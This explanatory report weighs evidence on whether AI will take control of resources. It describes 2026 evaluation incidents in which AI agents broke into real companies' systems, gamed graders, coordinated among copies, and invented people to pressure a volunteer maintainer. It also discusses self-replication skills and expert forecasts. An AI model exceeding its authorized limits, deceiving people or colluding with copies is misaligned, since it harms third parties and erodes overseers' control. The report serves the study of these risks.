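Revenue of less than 0.1 percent of world output is consistent with very different futures. AI services might become so cheap that they remain a small part of the economy, as computing has, even if people use them for nearly everything. Or their share might stay small only until AI can do the last essential tasks. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow about 100-fold to reach 10 percent of today's world output. This would take three years at Anthropic's latest quarterly growth rate of 47 percent, or 25 years at 20 percent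 a year.

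## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in tests and in the world

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had gone far beyond their instructions during tests of their hacking ability. Some broke into real companies' computers, and one tried to deceive a stranger. These incidents bear directly on the claim that AI would take control of resources, because the agents took resources without permission, which sales figures and share prices don't measure.

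### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI systems could exploit software flaws, and it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents instead found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6 percent took part in the messaging. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

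OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They got from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alarm on July 19. By then Hugging Face had already shut the agents out and announced that somebody had attacked it.

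The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. Many had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed, because the flaw they had to use didn't let them in. They looked for ways to fool the program that graded them, and tried to find clues about it at Hugging Face. METR concluded that understanding the scoring seemed to be a stronger motive than stealing answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

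OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training had started leaving each other messages in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

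### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations, across six runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests.

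In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it found there to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

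AISI found similar behavior in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

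Agents took unauthorized actions in about 1 in 12 runs at AISI, and broke into real systems in about 1 in 23,500 runs at Anthropic. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted many kinds of action besides break-ins. Both organizations had also switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, so neither rate is a good guide to how often agents would do such things in ordinary use.

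### What the agents acquired

In all three sets of incidents, agents obtained accounts or computing resources that nobody had told them to get:

| Agents | What they acquired | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Other people's accounts at Hugging Face and another service; a computer that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal; administrator accounts on OpenAI's own systems | Detailed report by OpenAI, partly supported by METR's investigation |
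| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | An email account and an account at a public software registry | Anthropic's own report |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Accounts under invented names, some of which later agents reused | AISI's own report; GitHub, the site involved, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules |

Mythos 5 made the clearest attempt to get money. It needed an email account to publish its software package, and a phone number to open the email account. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, and it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. Nobody had given it the purpose for which it sought the money, but the evidence is Anthropic's own description, published while the company was still discussing an outside review with METR.

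The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the three. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, and METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

METR also couldn't read most of the material itself, because a single transcript could be millions of words long. It gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found many errors in that work and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false records that the agents had created while learning to fool the grader, though METR found only small and obvious examples. METR therefore had to rely on AI to find out what AI had done, which is the main difficulty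 for owners who want to check the decisions AI makes for them.

### Early signs of resource-seeking, or badly designed tests

These incidents can be read as early signs of what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, since the agents sought accounts and computers as means to other goals. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The incidents can also be read as cases of agents only pursuing an assigned task, in tests that pushed them towards breaking the rules.

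The two readings partly overlap, because resources also help an agent pursue an assigned goal. For the claim that AI would take control of resources, the important dispute is whether agents would seek more resources than their task needs, and whether they would do so outside unusual tests.

Much of the evidence supports the narrower reading. Anthropic saw no sign of Claude pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls its agents' actions misaligned with "the goals of their assigned tasks", which doesn't imply that the agents had other long-term aims.

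The impossible tasks clearly affected the agents' behavior. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. One of the leading agents also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others reported that the company's systems had no connection to the test.

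But badly designed tests don't explain every case, since AISI found that some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and continued. Outside hacking tests, an OpenAI agent that needed online files to fill in a spreadsheet tried in May to break through the restrictions on its internet access.

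OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by getting into parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. Such attempts became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. This makes it less likely that the attack was a fluke of one test, because a system can carry behavior it learned in training into other work.

METR used AI to sort the reasons 100 agents wrote down for joining the attack. Learning about the grader was a reason for 97 agents, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. The last number is the best quantitative evidence that the agents were seeking resources. It isn't very strong evidence, since METR didn't check the sorting closely and agents usually had several reasons. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

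Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could help only other agents. An agent acting only to raise its own score would have no reason to do this. However, many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, and the models may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

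The incident also provides some evidence on whether copies of the same system would act together. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board in the hours before the attack, and over 90 percent quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR describes only one that refused for that reason. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Grace's hope that most copies would stick to their assigned work therefore looks weaker when the copies can talk to each other and face the same obstacle. The agents did hold back in some ways. When one suggested emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

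The incidents are good evidence that current AI agents will sometimes take resources they have no right to when this helps with a task, but much weaker evidence that agents seek resources for purposes beyond the task.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

Experiments could help show whether agents seek resources beyond what their tasks require. Testers could give an agent $100 for a task that costs $10 and see whether it looks for more money, which it would have little reason to do if its only goal were the task. They could also watch what the agent does after the task ends. An agent with a narrow goal should stop using the accounts it has opened, while one that valued resources more generally might hide them or keep them for later. If agents with very different but solvable tasks collected the same kinds of resources, that would support the theory of instrumental goals.

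Evidence from training would help too. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. The misbehavior would look like a fixable habit if it disappeared, even on impossible tasks, after OpenAI stopped rewarding agents for getting around restrictions. If it came back whenever agents became more capable, the resource-seeking explanation would be more plausible.

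In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on the same test, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems when given the instructions and software that customers' versions use. This suggests that the problem is much smaller in ordinary use. But if 5 percent of 20,000 agents would otherwise break into systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten that do. In July, one agent found the login details for Hugging Face and shared them with all the others.

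Any such experiment has to account for agents that may doubt their situation is real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An agent might therefore behave worse in a test than in the real world because it thinks nothing is at stake, or better because it suspects that somebody is watching.

### How far this is from lasting control

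The OpenAI agents could run commands on the servers they broke into, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents couldn't keep running without those computers. Early on July 12, many of the agents suddenly stopped, including all eleven that seemed most important in coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert.

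Switching the agents off was easy, but noticing what they had done took much longer. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic discovered in July actions that Claude had taken as early as April. Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

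To survive a shutdown, an AI system would have to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and keep the copies running. AISI tests the separate skills this would take, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. AISI cautions that success in these simplified tests doesn't mean a system could copy itself under real conditions. If copying took five steps and each worked 60 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of attempts would succeed. But an agent could repeat failed steps, and only one of many copies would have to succeed.

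An escaped copy would still need a lot of specialized hardware, whose owner might notice someone else using it. The copy could try to rent computers instead, but then it would need a steady income. It would also depend on people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips. To keep control of resources, it would have to control that whole supply chain, or be able to pay or force people to run it. The one agent in these incidents that looked for money couldn't get enough for a phone number, and none of the agents came close to lasting control of resources.

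## Surveys and forecasts

Neither these incidents nor the tests of paid work involved AI that could do every job, so several groups have asked experts to forecast what later systems will do, with dates and probabilities. Their questions cover the capability and cost claims fairly directly, but mostly cover the income claim through related measures such as inequality. The best-known question on control combines it with human extinction.

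### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, from people who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which amounts to a strong version of the capability and cost claims together. A second question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the combined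 answers imply a 50 percent chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should so be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute.

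*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, points to two differences between the two questions besides their definitions. First, only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain a gap of half a century only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. Second, the question about occupations comes after several questions about particular jobs. Respondents may then look for the job that would be hardest to automate, while "every task" may bring to mind ordinary tasks.

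Respondents may also consider different obstacles when answering the two questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that both questions ask what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. But laws, customers and professional bodies may be harder to ignore when thinking about a surgeon than about a task. Many respondents probably never noticed the conflict, because the survey puts most questions to only a random part of the sample.

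Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. When respondents are asked for the chance that a milestone will happen by a certain year, their answers imply later dates than when they are asked for the year when the chance will reach a certain level.

The combined dates also depend on how the analyst fits and combines the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few points, so the analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine everyone's curves. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 60, 60 and 0 percent. The median is 60 percent and the average is 40 percent, so the combined chance reaches 50 percent before 2050 if the analyst uses the median, but after 2050 if the analyst uses the average.

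Quoting only the 2042 date for tasks or only the 2098 date for occupations would be selective. The trend seems more informative than either date, since AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 19 years earlier and the date for occupations 40 years earlier.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

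The question was whether more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten, by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

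The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

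The definition fits the capability claim for non-physical work but not the cost claim, because an employer wouldn't normally pay five times a person's cost for the same work. But if costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, AI would become cheaper than the person in less than eight months.

Surprisingly, this panel's date is later than the 2042 date in AI Impacts' survey, even though that survey also requires machines to do physical work. The panel's date may be later because its definition is stricter about quality, and panelists might take years to agree that a system meets it. The difference may also come from who answered and how the questions were worded.

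Questions about what panelists will agree on have caused confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23 percent chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but later corrected this, as noted in a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who was certain of a borderline outcome that 23 percent of panelists would call "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that all of them would.

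### The record on benchmarks

Some of the panel's predictions can already be checked. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI system on METR's measure could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a system that reached 3.1 hours, so more than 80 percent of the expected increase had happened in under three weeks.

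The median expert also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. AI may have reached it already. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is for 50 percent reliability, and its horizon at 80 percent is still about five times shorter, then its 80 percent horizon is about eight hours. METR has changed its tasks since the survey, so this is only a rough test of the forecast.

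The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results had led the Institute to conclude that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but it is hard to know how much earlier. Software benchmarks have improved especially quickly, while the panel's definition of AGI requires success in every non-physical occupation. An expert could therefore badly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

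### Faster forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group's already short timelines have become slightly shorter. The group forecasts a much narrower milestone than AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

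Its original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, then projects when a company will have that much. The newer version also uses AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on developers' productivity.

A simpler calculation shows why such forecasts give early dates even if the required horizon is very uncertain. Suppose AI starts with a horizon of a 40-hour week:

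| Horizon required | Time needed if it doubles every 3.6 months | Time needed if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year of work | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten years of work | 32 months | 63 months |

Even the last case takes little more than five years. Anyone who forecasts a date around 2050 for all non-physical work has to expect the trend to slow a great deal or other work to lag far behind software. Limits on chips, energy or money could slow progress.

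Forecasters also disagree about whether AI that can write software would speed up AI research enough to automate everything else soon afterwards. If it would, the remaining milestones would follow quickly after the Automated Coder. Automating coding would speed up research much less if research also needs scarce compute for experiments, or good judgment about which experiments to run.

The forecasts also disagree partly because they use different standards of quality. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate from their tests that AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. But they count work of "minimally sufficient quality", while the Institute's panel has to imagine AI that beats nine out of ten professionals, so both forecasts could be right.

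### Jobs, growth and income

Economists have made fewer forecasts that bear on the income claim. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of GDP growth, productivity, inequality and labor-force participation (the proportion of adults who have or want a job). None of these measures the labor share. In Restrepo's model, the labor share can fall to nearly zero while everyone keeps working, so even a perfect forecast of participation might not show that fall.

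The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes economists as divided. Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI eliminates, while others argue that widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The economic models differ in much the same way.

Surveys show that many other experts are worried, but their worry is weak evidence of where income will go. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They put the chance that "inequality and unemployment" would lead to catastrophic outcomes by 2030 at more than 10 percent, even with practical countermeasures. But one example of a catastrophic outcome was a loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold that is less than 0.1 percent of annual world output. Experts could therefore forecast a catastrophic outcome without expecting workers to receive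 little of the world's income.

The same experts also estimated a more than 10 percent chance that the centralization of power would lead to catastrophic outcomes. This estimate is much more relevant to whether a few people will control most resources than to whether AI will.

### Human disempowerment

The best-known survey question on losing control comes from AI Impacts. It asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of AI advances, as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In December 2024 the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26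 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The chance that the control claim is true could be higher or lower than these numbers. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count as extinction even though AI controlled nothing. If AI managed nearly all resources and people lived well, some respondents might not call it severe disempowerment.

Wording affects these answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the median answer was 10 percent for a version limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, twice the median for the general question. The general question covers those disasters and others, so its median should have been at least as high. Respondents may have found the danger more plausible after reading how it could happen.

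Asking researchers to name their main concern can give a very different impression. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 percent were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46 percent about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

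*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how AI models answered AI Impacts' question. Their answer of 10% matches the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but it adds little evidence because the models learned from text that people wrote, which probably included reports of these surveys.

### Who answers

People who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey's risk figures. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk estimate of 5 percent, so the 2023 result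 can't be due only to worried people being more likely to respond.

This doesn't rule out other kinds of bias. Only 10 percent of those invited answered the 2024 survey, down from 15 percent in 2023. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey draws on published authors and these companies publish less than they used to.

Surveys that include few researchers from the leading AI companies could give dates that are too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. The company researchers see unreleased systems, but they have chosen to work there and may profit if they are right. A survey with more of them would probably give earlier dates,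 though not necessarily more accurate ones.

The 2024 answers also predate the break-ins of summer 2026, and opinion may have changed. In December 2024, 34 percent of researchers wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years and 34 percent wanted it to develop faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The break-ins could explain the difference, but so could differences in the sample or the question.

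### Forecasts nobody can score

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, since none has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute can check who predicts AI benchmark results well, but doing so is weak evidence of understanding the motives of future AI systems or how governments would respond to them. Forecasters can extend a benchmark trend and learn within a year whether it held, but they have no comparable trend for takeovers. A forecaster who gave a takeover a 1 percent chance and one who gave it 50 percent would look equally good as long as no takeover happened.

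People who aren't used to probabilities might also say 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. This could affect some of the low answers, but it can't easily explain why a quarter of researchers gave 25 percent or more.

Grace argues that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses, though she doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She also argues that the survey refutes the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey is good evidence against that belief, but much weaker evidence that the chance of disempowerment is 10 percent rather than 1 percent or 40 percent.
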